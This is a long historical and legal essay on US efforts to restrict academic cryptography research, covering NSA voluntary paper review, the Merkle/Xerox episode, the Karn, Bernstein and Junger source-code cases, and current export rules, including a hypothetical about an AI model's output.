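The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at Inman's request. The NSF paid for it. The nine members included university administrators, mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, and the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. One of the computer scientists, George Davida, had received an NSA secrecy order two years earlier.

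The members neither asked for nor received security clearances, so nobody could describe to them the danger they had to judge. In its December 1980 report to the U.S. Congress, the House Committee on Government Operations welcomed the talks but objected that the public members had taken the threat on faith. The committee had also found that by mid-September the members still had no copies of the Justice Department's 1978 opinion that the export rules were unconstitutional where they stopped scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. Pierce writes that the NSA did tell the group about this opinion, but Inman had testified that his lawyers and the Pentagon's disagreed with it. The members may therefore have learned of the best legal argument against controls mainly from an agency that rejected it.

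The group first considered a compulsory scheme that the NSA supported. Anyone who wrote a paper on cryptography, as the NSA defined the subject, would have had to send it to the agency before publication. The agency also outlined a law that could work through either review before publication or criminal penalties afterwards. Either version would have covered an undefined core of cryptologic information whose publication was "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security". The agency mentioned some form of court review, but publishing without a licence from the NSA would have been a crime.

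The members rejected the compulsory scheme. According to Wallerstein, they felt unable to assess how much secrecy the country needed and thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a request than with an order. Landau reports in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that they approved a two-year trial of voluntary review on 5 January 1981. Davida, the only member who did not accept the plan, wrote a minority report.

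The NSA had told the group that it preferred a voluntary agreement but might still ask Congress for the power to review papers. The members were therefore choosing between a system they could help design and one that Congress might impose later. The agency had applied some pressure before anyone volunteered, though this doesn't make the members' choice unreasonable.

### How a paper passed through review

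Suppose that in 1982 a mathematician found a much faster way to factor large numbers, which would weaken RSA. (Landau wondered whether the NSA would try to suppress work of this kind.) Under the group's plan, her paper would go through these steps:

1. The NSA announces which subjects it wants to see, after consulting the professional societies. Factoring is one of them.
2. She sends her manuscript to a journal. If she is willing, she sends the NSA a copy at the same time.
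3. The agency's staff read it while the journal's referees do. They have promised to be prompt, although Wallerstein and Landau mention no fixed number of days like the 60 in Adleman's grant.
4. The agency either clears the paper or asks her to change a passage, remove it or delay publication. It explains its reasons "to the extent feasible".
5. If she disagrees, she can ask for the opinion of a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two of its members and the President's science adviser appoints three.
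6. She decides what to do. Neither she nor the journal has to take part or to accept any change.

The committee was meant to help when the NSA could not tell an author why it objected to a paper. Its members would have top security clearances, so the NSA could explain its reasons to them. The author would then at least know whether three people from outside the agency found the objection convincing. But the White House chose those three, researchers could not appoint any members, and the NSA did not have to follow the committee's advice.

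The NSA worried that by the time its staff objected to a paper, an editor and several referees would already have copies. Sending papers to the agency first would have reduced this risk, but it would have delayed every author's publication by the length of the review. Researchers competing to publish first had good reason to refuse that.

The professional societies gave the system limited support. The American Mathematical Society agreed to publicise the NSA's requests without endorsing them. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, encouraged authors to send in their papers but did not ask whether they had. An author could therefore ignore the system and still publish in the usual journals without having to explain why.

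### How many papers, and how many objections

Few figures survive, and they do not fit together well. *Twelve year flashback to Admiral Bobby Inman* (Gilmore, 1994) reproduces a newspaper report from January 1982 in which Schwartz, who had just left the NSA, said the agency had reviewed about 25 papers and found no problems. Later in 1982, Wallerstein put the total at about 46. The NSA had thought two of them had implications for national security, and it reached an arrangement in both cases that satisfied everyone. Landau, writing two years after the group's vote, gives a total of 35, with "minor changes" suggested to two. She may have used an older count. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93 per cent of the papers it received (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*).

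The spokeswoman's figure implies that the NSA had some objection to about 7 per cent of papers, compared with 4 per cent (two of 46) in Wallerstein's count. The difference may mean nothing, because Markoff gives no total and Wallerstein's sample is very small. Even if those 46 papers had been a random selection, the true share that worried the NSA could have been anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 15 per cent.

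It is also unclear how much of the field took part. Wallerstein writes that a few dozen researchers published fewer than 100 cryptography papers a year. If the 46 papers arrived over about a year and a half, they made up at least roughly a third of the field's output. But Pierce quotes the journalist James Bamford's judgment that the intended participants had "all but officially ignored" the system. Both accounts could be partly right. MIT already sent the NSA all its cryptography papers, so a few cooperative institutions could have supplied many of the 46 while most researchers elsewhere sent nothing.

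No figures are known for authors who refused changes, papers that were never submitted or projects that researchers dropped to avoid trouble. The approval rate of 93 per cent shows that the NSA rarely objected to the papers it was sent. It is not a reliable estimate for other work, because researchers who objected to review could stay out of it. Even the direction of the error is unclear, because researchers might have submitted only papers they thought harmless, which would make the field look safer than it was, or only the ones that worried them, which would have the opposite effect. The papers from MIT would be better evidence because the university sent all of them, but no separate count is known.

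The NSA also had reason to worry despite a high approval rate, because its main fear was what Wallerstein calls a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough that gets published and does serious damage. If such a paper comes along once in a decade, finding 44 of 46 papers harmless is weak evidence about the risk. The agency expected the risk to grow as more people entered the field. A voluntary system was poorly suited to catching such a paper, since a researcher with a famous result has the most to gain from publishing it at once.

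### The majority's argument

The majority started from the working hypothesis that some cryptography papers could harm national security. The members had at first been reluctant to let security restrictions limit their choices. The record of review gives the hypothesis slight support. The NSA had concerns about two papers, but only the agency and the authors could judge how serious the problems were. Landau described the changes as minor, which suggests that the problems were small.

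The majority also assumed that a request would win more cooperation than an order. This was probably right, given the protest that the secrecy orders and Meyer's letter had caused, although nobody tried the compulsory scheme. Pierce nevertheless declared in 1984 that voluntary review had failed. He judged it by the NSA's own test, uniform review of every relevant paper, which no voluntary system could pass. He wanted Congress to pass a law for limited compulsory review, with better legal protection for authors than the export rules gave.

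Earlier voluntary censorship had worked best when officials asked for something narrow. According to Pierce, a system for the American press largely failed in the First World War because newspapers outside it printed what its members held back. An attempt in 1954 to stop businesses from sending unclassified strategic data abroad also had little effect. In the Second World War, however, the Office of Censorship listed particular types of military information that would help the enemy, and compliance was generally good. The NSA was asking for cooperation in peacetime, and it could not easily list precisely which results were dangerous. A list of the ciphers it did not want people to attack would have told foreign governments which ciphers to worry about.

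Finally, the majority relied on the freedom to refuse as a protection for authors. It did protect a professor with a secure job and no government contracts, but it gave less protection to a junior researcher or an employee of a company that sold equipment to the NSA.

### Davida's dissent

Davida opposed any restraint on publication. He questioned whether the NSA's attempt to control it was legal and cited the Justice Department's opinion. That opinion was a strong argument against a compulsory scheme but a weaker one against the proposed plan, because authors could refuse. His objection was stronger if authors agreed only because they feared what the government would do next.

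He also argued that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge that people could apply directly to real systems. The NSA's own staff partly agreed. Boak told his audience that it was difficult to distinguish "crypto-mathematics" from other mathematics, especially in the study of hard computational problems. Mathematicians had studied factoring, for example, for centuries before anyone built a cipher on it. A reviewer who tried to catch every relevant result would have to read papers from large parts of mathematics, written by people who might have no idea that the NSA was interested.

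Davida feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. A year after the vote, Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, gave him some reason to worry. On 7 January 1982, Inman warned a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science of a coming "tidal wave" of public anger. He said congressional investigators were about to show that the Soviet Union had acquired most of the new technology in its military build-up from the United States. If scientists did not accept voluntary review, he said, the resulting laws would probably restrict them more severely. He suggested that review might extend to computer hardware and software, lasers, manufacturing methods and even crop projections.

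The cryptography trial was weak evidence for such an expansion. Wallerstein pointed out that cryptography was unusually easy to review because it had few researchers, few papers and a single agency that understood the subject and used it every day. In most other sciences, officials would find it much harder to judge what effect a paper could have. Inman's evidence also concerned technology in general, and Schwartz's 25 harmless papers gave no indication that cryptographers had caused much of the loss.

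The tidal wave did not arrive, and Gilmore, a computer consultant and campaigner for open cryptography, wrote in 1994 that there had instead been a wave of support for free expression. He said about half of the technical societies had changed their rules to forbid closed or censored meetings. Congress did not make review of cryptography papers compulsory in the 1980s, so Davida's prediction about the law was wrong for that decade. But Inman had used the voluntary system in much the way Davida feared, as a model for other sciences and as a milder alternative to a law.

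Davida's broadest claim was that open research benefited the public far more than it harmed the NSA. Like Hellman, he argued that weak commercial security itself endangered the country. Landau gives the example of the Soviet grain purchases of 1972 and 1973. Long-distance calls travelled by microwave without encryption, and the Soviets learned enough from listening to calls to and from the Department of Agriculture to buy record amounts.

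Outside experts supported much of this argument. Walling, Parker and Wood (1981) drew on the views of more than 60 specialists in the United States and Europe for *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, a study for the Commerce Department. They concluded that the government had a duty to weigh civilian needs against the Pentagon's, and that existing policy dealt almost entirely with military and diplomatic secrecy. They expected powerful encryption to cost almost nothing per device within five to ten years, and thought that digital signatures would make new kinds of business possible. They warned that the United States could lose some of its lead in technology if officials discouraged the research.

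But Walling and colleagues could examine only the civilian side, because their project was unclassified. They said that experts would not reach a consensus, partly because many of the facts were secret. Boak also had some evidence that the need was less urgent than its advocates thought. Four years after the government published DES, customers had not rushed to buy equipment that used it, perhaps because they saw less danger than the NSA did. Later reliance on public-key cryptography shows that Davida was right about where commerce was heading. But he was confident that the benefits far outweighed the NSA's loss of intelligence, even though he could not know how large that loss would be.

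Davida also predicted that withholding results would affect the direction and quality of research. A panel advising the NSF agreed in July 1981, calling the review system "unnecessary, unprecedented, and likely to cause damage". The panel worried that the foundation's tight budget would allow the NSA to dominate the field. Yet over the next two years, the NSF received 10 per cent more proposals in cryptology, the same growth as in other areas of theoretical computer science. Landau thought it too early to draw conclusions, and nobody could tell from a count of proposals which questions people had decided to avoid. One researcher had turned down an NSF grant because he feared that the NSA would control his work. The general decline Davida predicted had not happened by 1989, when he himself described the United States as the leading country in cryptographic research, though he complained that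 the NSA had bullied academics and that the country had no products to show for its lead.

He advised the NSA to do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others". This was difficult because, although the agency could hire more mathematicians, it could not stop a foreign government from abandoning a cipher that a published paper had shown to be weak.

### Ralph Merkle's ciphers

In 1989 Ralph Merkle, one of the two students who had stood beside Hellman on stage in 1977, was working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California. His paper *A Software Encryption Function* described two new ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, and a method called Snefru for detecting changes to a file.

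Merkle wanted to make strong encryption fast on ordinary computers. The designers of DES had intended it for special chips, and he estimated that in software it ran 5 to 10 times more slowly than an equally secure cipher designed for software would. He agreed with Hellman and Diffie that its 56-bit key was too short. Khufu could use keys of up to 512 bits. It takes 64 bits of the message at a time, mixes in some key material, splits the result into a left and a right half, and repeats a short routine:

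1. Read the last 8 bits of the left half as a number from 0 to 255.
2. Look up that number in a secret table, where each entry is 32 bits long.
3. Compare the entry with the right half bit by bit. Write 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. This is the new right half.
4. Rotate the left half to bring different bits to the end, then swap the halves.

Merkle expected most users to run 16, 24 or 32 rounds, with a new table after every eight, and to finish by mixing in more key material. The computer makes the tables from the user's key, so a receiver with the same key can make the same tables and run the rounds backwards. Comparing a half with the same entry a second time restores the original bits. Each round needs only a few simple operations, so a workstation of the time could encrypt 4 to 8 million bits a second. Khufu has to prepare its tables in advance, so it suits large amounts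 of data, while Khafre skips this step and is better for short messages.

Cryptographers call such tables S-boxes. DES uses them too, and its designers had kept the rules for choosing them secret. Merkle wrote that publishing such rules would be better, so that people could check for hidden weaknesses. Markoff reports that the NSA had restricted information about DES's S-boxes, which may explain why Merkle's paper attracted attention. An agency that intercepts messages would also not have welcomed a fast, free cipher that anyone could run without special equipment.

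Xerox showed the paper to government officials because it wanted a licence to export a computer program. Its executives said the NSA had reviewed the paper and asked the company not to publish it. The NSA's spokeswoman said the agency had no record of any review. If Xerox was right, the agency's records omitted at least one serious objection, and the spokeswoman's 93 per cent figure may have omitted it too.

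Xerox decided not to publish the paper. Gilmore (1989) wrote in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* that Merkle had telephoned to say the NSA had threatened to stop buying from a division of Xerox if the paper came out. William Spencer, the company's head of research, told Markoff that it was a business decision and that NSA pressure had nothing to do with it. Gilmore was repeating what others had told him, and Spencer had an obvious reason to deny that a customer could silence his researchers. In both accounts, no law prevented publication, and Xerox, rather than Merkle, made the choice.

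Gilmore already had a copy. Merkle had given the paper to several colleagues for comment, and one of them, troubled by the restriction, had passed it on. On 13 July 1989 Gilmore announced that he would sell printed copies to anyone for $10. About twenty minutes later, he posted the full text on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that carried it to more than 8,000 sites worldwide.

Gilmore had chosen this order because the export rules exempted information that was already public. He argued that the paper was published once he had sold copies, so he could then lawfully send it abroad. The government did not prosecute him and Xerox did not sue. Merkle wrote to the sites that had received the paper to say he disagreed with what Gilmore had done. Gilmore had said that Merkle wanted the work released but had not asked him to release it.

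Anyone with a copy could have done the same. The NSA's request, if it made one, had worked on a company with a great deal to lose, but it could not bind an outsider who sold the agency nothing. Publication also took minutes, much less time than even a prompt review. Once researchers were routinely exchanging drafts by computer, officials could no longer expect to stop a result at the journal.

### How the system faded

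Voluntary review was still in use in the summer of 1989. Markoff reported that many universities and corporate laboratories cooperated with the NSA, and that some researchers thought the arrangement workable. The practice seems to have lost importance gradually, without a formal end. Its success depended on a small group of people who knew each other and were on good terms with the agency. As companies hired cryptographers and research grew in other countries, a smaller share of the people who might publish a surprising result had reason to send it to the NSA. Authors gained little from taking part beyond the agency's good will and some reassurance that they were not doing harm.

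In June 1992 the NSA answered written questions from the *Houston Chronicle*. *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992) reproduces the exchange in full. Asked about its interests in public cryptography, the agency said only that it kept up with activity in the field. It did not mention reviewing papers, but the newspaper had not asked about that, so the omission does not prove that the reviews had ended. The agency said much more about export licences for encryption products, which it reviewed case by case and companies could not legally ignore.

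## Export rules, the courts and the exemption for open research, 1978 to 2026

Authors could ignore the NSA's voluntary review, but exporting a cipher machine without a licence was illegal. Joseph Meyer had claimed in 1977 that the same law applied to research papers. If he was right, the export rules were a prior restraint, a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before it happens. US courts rarely permit prior restraints. They accept punishment after publication more readily, because a jury can then consider what someone published and what harm it did.

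### The Justice Department's opinions

President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked the Justice Department whether the arms export rules could lawfully cover civilian research on ciphers. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, replied on 11 May 1978 in *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*. It concluded that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional because it restrained the publication of ideas without meaningful safeguards.

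The Supreme Court had set out such safeguards in a 1965 case about film censorship. A censor has to decide quickly, and if he wants to stop a film, he has to go to court himself and prove his case. Under the arms rules, by contrast, a mathematician had to apply for permission and wait, and officials had wide discretion to refuse. The lawyers thought a review scheme with precise guidelines and proper safeguards might still be lawful.

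The State Department left the rules as they were. In 1980 Miles Foy, a Justice Department lawyer, told the House Committee on Government Operations that two later events had eased the problem. The first was a federal appeals court ruling in the case of Edler Industries, a company convicted of giving French firms unlicensed help with missile parts. The court read the rules narrowly, as covering only people who knowingly helped a foreign enterprise make or use weapons. The second was a State Department bulletin that adopted much the same reading.

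When the State Department drafted new rules, the Office of Legal Counsel objected again. Its *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) summarises its 1981 advice that the government could require a licence from a firm that helped a foreign company develop sensitive technology. Without a grave and immediate threat, however, the government could not require one from a university lecturer, or from an engineer who talked about theory with foreign friends at home, merely because a listener might take the information abroad. In the 1984 memo, the office went further on published work, writing that it could not "conceive of circumstances" in which the government could constitutionally restrict the export of information that was already public.

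Courts do not have to follow these opinions, and a researcher could not have relied on one as a complete defence. But lawyers in the Carter and Reagan administrations reached similar conclusions three times in six years, which would have made a prosecution for publishing a paper awkward to justify.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 a judge stopped the Wisconsin magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked this out from public sources. On 27 February the managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that a significant part was secret and offered to help rewrite the article. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

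Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He thought the article could save a medium-sized country from wasting time on bad designs, though he did not think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from it alone, since that takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. Only five countries had the bomb some 26 years after the first American test, and Warren considered further delay valuable even if others would eventually succeed.

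He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war.

The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren replied that the history described events at least three years old, and that the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment. The most vital difference, he said, was that Congress had passed a law about nuclear weapons, the Atomic Energy Act. The act covers "all data concerning" their design, whoever produces it. It forbids people to disclose such data if they have reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it lets the government ask a court for an injunction.

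Congress has passed nothing like this for cryptography. The Invention Secrecy Act covers patent applications. Another law makes it a crime to publish certain classified information about codes and communications intelligence. The president's order on classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so an attack that a professor discovers on her own is unclassified, however dangerous it may be.

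Warren added, however, that he would have granted the injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act, because publication was likely to cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Government lawyers could cite this statement against publishing a cryptography paper, but it is fairly weak support because Warren was a trial judge and did not need the point to decide the case.

The injunction against *The Progressive*, the best-known American injunction against a technical article, lasted about six months, and no higher court ever ruled on it. A later district court ruling in the case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (W.D. Wis. 1979), records the magazine's argument that the key concepts were already public. Judge Warren kept the injunction in place, but other publications then printed the information. The government gave up, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to Middle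 Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

### The Corson report

The Commerce Department had its own export rules for goods and information with both civilian and military uses. In February 1980 it told the American Vacuum Society to withdraw its invitations to Soviet, East European and Chinese scientists for a California conference on bubble memories, a new way of storing computer data. The Chinese delegates were already on their way. After the State Department objected, Commerce let them attend, but every foreign participant had to promise not to pass unpublished information to anyone from the Soviet bloc.

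Such disputes, and Inman's warning in 1982 about technology reaching the Soviet Union, led the National Academy of Sciences to appoint a panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. Wallerstein wrote his study of the cryptography reviews as an appendix to its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had obtained a good deal of American technology, but found that open scientific communication accounted for very little of it. It recommended no restrictions on university research unless a technology met all four of these conditions:

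1. It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
2. It has identifiable, direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves techniques of production.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or any other friendly country that has it protects it equally well.

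RSA would probably have failed this test in 1977, because it was years from practical use and, by Inman's account, foreign governments adopted the new ciphers slowly. A practical attack on a widely used cipher would be more likely to meet the first three conditions. The fourth is much harder to meet, because mathematicians in many countries study the same published ciphers, and American officials cannot know how close those mathematicians are to finding the same attack.

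Even when research met all four conditions, the panel preferred mild measures if officials did not think classification was appropriate. A sponsor could ask for a copy of a paper and take up to 60 days to suggest changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. According to the National Research Council, the panel also argued that a policy of "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American security. This argument depended on the United States staying ahead by working faster than its rivals. That is less reassuring for code-breaking, where a rival who reads one paper may be able to use the attack immediately.

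### National Security Decision Directive 189

President Reagan made much of this advice policy on 21 September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive covers fundamental research, which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes industrial development and other work normally kept private for commercial or security reasons.

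Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control of federally funded work, the government has to classify it. Officials may not tell researchers to keep unclassified work secret unless a statute allows this. An agency therefore has to decide whether a subject is really secret, preferably before the work begins, and a university that does not accept classified work can decline the grant.

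The George W. Bush administration confirmed in 2001 that the directive was still in force, but the protection it gives researchers is limited. Its rule about classification applies only to federally funded research, so it does not cover a company that pays for its own work. It leaves export law in place because that law rests on statutes. A president can also replace the directive without asking Congress, because it is a statement of policy.

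### Philip Karn's disk

By the 1990s, cryptographers wanted to publish computer programs as well as papers. Source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can explain an idea to a colleague, but a computer can also turn it into a working cipher. The National Research Council reports that, as of 1996, most encryption software with keys longer than 40 bits was on the State Department's munitions list. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a machine that tried a million a second would test them all in about 13 days.

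In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the U.S. State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with many pages of source code. Officials said he could export the book freely. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code. The department ruled that the disk was a munition because it held software capable of keeping information secret, and rejected his argument that the code was already public.

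Officials thought the difference between the disk and the book mattered because anyone with the disk could compile the programs at once, whereas a reader of the book had to type or scan them first. That extra step would delay a careless foreign user by a few days, but it would not delay a foreign intelligence service, which had staff who could type in the programs.

Karn sued, and lost in March 1996. Judge Charles Richey held that courts could not review the decision to put the disk on the munitions list. He was willing to assume that the code was speech, but thought the government was controlling it because of what it could do, not because of the ideas in it, so the government needed to show only a substantial interest and a reasonably narrow rule.

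Karn appealed, and in January 1997 the appeal court sent the case back because the government had just moved most encryption to different export rules. Government lawyers then filed a new motion, the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, arguing that Karn's programs "indisputably" needed a licence under those rules too. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, and the case then ended without a ruling on them.

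### Daniel Bernstein's Snuffle

Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, when he wrote a program called Snuffle. It turns a hash function, a routine that scrambles any input into a short string of bits, into a cipher:

1. The sender hashes her secret key together with some of the encrypted text she has already sent.
2. She combines the result with the next piece of her message, using the same bit-by-bit comparison as Merkle's Khufu, and sends the outcome.
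3. The receiver has the same key and has received the same encrypted text, so he can compute the same hash and undo the comparison.

The export rules were lenient about hash functions, which people use to detect changes to a file, but treated ciphers as weapons. Bernstein had shown that a short program, Snuffle, could turn a hash function into a cipher. In 1992 he asked whether he could publish it. Officials told him he needed a licence because they classed Snuffle as a "stand-alone cryptographic algorithm", according to a later ruling in the case, *Bernstein v. U.S.* They did not concede that his academic paper needed no licence until after he sued in 1995.

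In Bernstein's case, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech. That December, she held that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. The government moved encryption to the Commerce Department's rules the same month, so Bernstein had to challenge those as well. He won again in August 1997, when Patel noted that the new rules treated encryption software differently from other software.

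The appeal court upheld the lower court judge's ruling by two votes to one on 6 May 1999, according to *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations* (2003), a note by the law firm Barnes Richardson. Judge Fletcher wrote that the rules worked as a licensing scheme for scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate safeguards. The dissenting judge thought source code was more like a tool than an essay because people used it mainly to make a computer do something.

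On 30 September 1999 the court withdrew Fletcher's opinion and agreed to rehear the appeal before a larger panel, so the opinion is no longer a precedent. The larger panel never decided the case, because the government changed the rules a few months later. In 2002 Bernstein's lawyers argued in *Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* that the revised rules were still vague, too broad and a prior restraint. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 because the government was not making a concrete threat to enforce the rules against Bernstein.

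### The Commerce Department takes over

On 15 November 1996, President Clinton ordered the transfer of export controls on civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, while military encryption stayed with the State Department. Exporters could now deal with an agency that normally helped American trade, but they still needed licences for most strong encryption. In the order, Clinton also wrote that encryption software was controlled because of its function rather than any information it might convey, which was the government's argument in the source code cases.

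The new rules kept the distinction that Karn had challenged, requiring a licence to export encryption code in electronic form but not in a printed book. Peter Junger, who taught computer law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for his students. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted needed a licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code without a licence, but he would need one for the electronic version.

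The trial judge ruled against Junger in 1998, holding that source code was mainly functional. The appeal court reversed that decision on 4 April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government could still regulate what the code does if it had a good enough reason, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider under the latest rules. No court went on to decide whether the licensing itself was lawful.

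Export rules dated 14 January 2000 let companies sell most encryption products abroad after a single technical review, whatever the key length, except to a few embargoed countries. Anyone could post freely available source code if they told the government where it was. Since 2021 this notice has been required only for non-standard cryptography, meaning methods neither adopted by a recognised standards body nor otherwise published.

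Of the three cases, only Junger's produced an appeals court ruling on source code that still stands. The ruling binds federal courts in four states, and judges elsewhere can follow it if they find it persuasive, but it leaves open how strong the government's reasons for restricting source code must be. The government never had to defend its licensing of source code before the Supreme Court, because it had given up most of the disputed rules by the time a case might have got there.

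### The export rules today

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations now cover most civilian work on codes. They do not cover published information, which includes anything freely available in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. An author can also send an unpublished manuscript to co-authors, editors and reviewers at home or abroad, provided she intends to make it public if a journal or conference accepts it.

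The fundamental research exemption protects results before they are ready to publish. It covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily share widely, as long as the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. The work can take place outside a university. The exemption still applies if a sponsor checks a draft for the sponsor's trade secrets or delays it briefly to apply for a patent, but not if the sponsor can forbid publication. Researchers who volunteer for government review keep the exemption for any release that complies with the outcome of the review.

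Information outside these exemptions may need a licence even if it never leaves the country. If an employer shows controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. US green card holders do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose. Justice Department lawyers had doubts about such rules from an early stage, and warned in *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* that a proposed version would require licences for a wide variety of protected speech. They thought the government could cover much more if it punished harmful disclosures afterwards instead of requiring a licence first.

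The control list covers code-breaking tools as well as encryption tools. It includes products designed to defeat cryptography and recover keys or messages, and the software and technology for developing them.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department added quantum computers to its export control list. Whether a machine needs a licence depends on its number of working physical qubits and on how often an operation between two of them fails. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits is on the list only if it makes at most one error in 10,000 operations. For 100 to 199 qubits, the limit is one in 1,000. The error limit keeps rising with the number of qubits, because a larger machine can be useful despite more errors. Every machine with 2,000 or more qubits is on the list, whatever its error rate. Google's proposed attack on elliptic curves would need far more qubits than that.

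The 2024 rule also covers technology for developing or producing these computers, such as an unpublished method for making better qubits. A new version of Shor's algorithm is a way of using the computer, so it probably falls outside this part of the list, though the controls on code-breaking tools might still apply. To avoid disrupting laboratories, the department issued a general licence that let employers keep sharing the technology with most foreign staff but required them to report on staff from certain countries, including China.

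### A professor's preprint

Suppose a professor with no government grant finds a much faster attack on a lattice-based cryptosystem, discusses it with a Chinese doctoral student, and then posts a paper about it on a public website. Export law does not prevent either step, because the research exemption covers the conversations and the paper counts as published information as soon as it is online. If she includes a program with the paper, she may have to notify the government, but she does not need its approval.

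Officials could still ask a court for an injunction before a researcher posts a paper. Their case would be strongest if the paper described an attack that let anyone with an ordinary computer read military messages immediately. They would compare this with the movements of troop ships, which the Supreme Court has long said the government may keep out of print in wartime. They would also quote Warren's remark that he did not need a statute. They could add that even a few weeks' delay would give engineers time to replace the cipher.

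The professor's lawyers would reply that Congress has known about the issue since at least 1980 but has given judges no power to stop such papers. They would also argue that publication lets the cipher's users protect themselves. Warren saw no reason why the public needed the technical details of a bomb, but banks and hospitals do need to know which cipher has failed. They may not need the full method, so the government's case would be stronger if it asked the professor only to withhold the working details for a short time. The government would have great difficulty showing immediate harm from an attack that needs a quantum computer nobody has built.

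### A company's unpublished algorithm

Neither exemption covers a company that finds the same attack and keeps it as a trade secret, because the company has not published the method and does not intend to. If the method counts as technology for developing code-breaking software, emailing it to an office in India is an export, and so is explaining it to an Indian engineer in California. An exception usually lets American companies share encryption technology with their own foreign staff for internal work, though not with nationals of embargoed countries. The company would have more difficulty sharing the method with outside consultants or a foreign customer.

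Yet it could publish the whole method tomorrow without a licence. The rules can therefore be stricter about telling one foreign consultant than about telling the whole world. The government can defend this by pointing out that a private transfer gives one foreign party a secret advantage, while publication at least warns the people at risk. A paid transfer to a foreign firm also resembles the Edler case, in which the exporter was helping a business make something.

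The company would argue that explaining a theorem is speech, whoever pays for it. Two mathematicians discussing a proof in an office are much more like the engineer with foreign friends than a firm supplying missile parts. The company might also argue that a theorem about lattices is general mathematics, several steps away from a working product. That argument would weaken as the company turned the theorem into code.

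The company's position is less certain under coordinated disclosure, where it might, for example, tell software makers first and publish after 90 days. If it set that date itself and remains free to publish, it can reasonably say that it intends to publish and that the research exemption applies. But if it has signed a contract that lets a customer or an agency postpone publication indefinitely, it has accepted a restriction and probably has to treat the method as controlled until the restriction ends.

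### An AI model's output

Suppose an AI model at an American laboratory writes a new attack, and the first person to read it is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. Under the rules, letting a foreign national see controlled technology can count as releasing it. But the laboratory could not have applied for a licence to show her the attack, because nobody knew it existed.

If the laboratory runs the project as open research and intends to publish the results, it has a good claim to the exemption. The rule depends on the nature of the research and the researchers' intent, and does not require a human to have had the idea. A laboratory that decides what to publish only after seeing each result has a weaker claim and might have to rely on the exception for a company's own staff.

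The government could argue that the First Amendment gives less protection here than in Bernstein's case. A model has no rights, and when an employee opens the file, no human author has yet tried to tell her anything. On this view, the laboratory is giving her access to a valuable technical product, as it would by letting her inspect a machine. The Commerce Department has already shown that it is willing to apply export controls to AI, using them against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

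The laboratory can answer that the First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information. The Supreme Court upheld that right in 1965 for Americans whose foreign political mail the Post Office was withholding. An employee who asks a model a question, reads the answer and discusses it with colleagues is doing research, and requiring a licence before she could read the answer would burden that research. This seems the better argument when staff are working on mathematics together. It is less convincing when the output is a finished program that recovers keys, since even the judges who ruled for Junger accepted that the government may regulate what code does.

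## Secret and open code-breaking compared, 1970 to 2024

Most of these disputes rest on two factual claims. Officials such as Inman assumed that secrecy gives the government time, because outsiders would need years to find what it already knew. Supporters of open research answer that codes become stronger when anyone may attack them. Enough secrets have come out since 1970, and enough public attacks have succeeded or failed, to test both claims.

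The measure that matters for the first claim is lead time, the time between a secret discovery and its independent rediscovery in public.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

James Ellis thought of public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman did. He worked for the branch of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that protected official communications. In the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to manage the huge numbers of secret keys they needed. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that nobody looked for a way round this, because it seemed that a receiver had to know something an eavesdropper did not in order to read a message securely.

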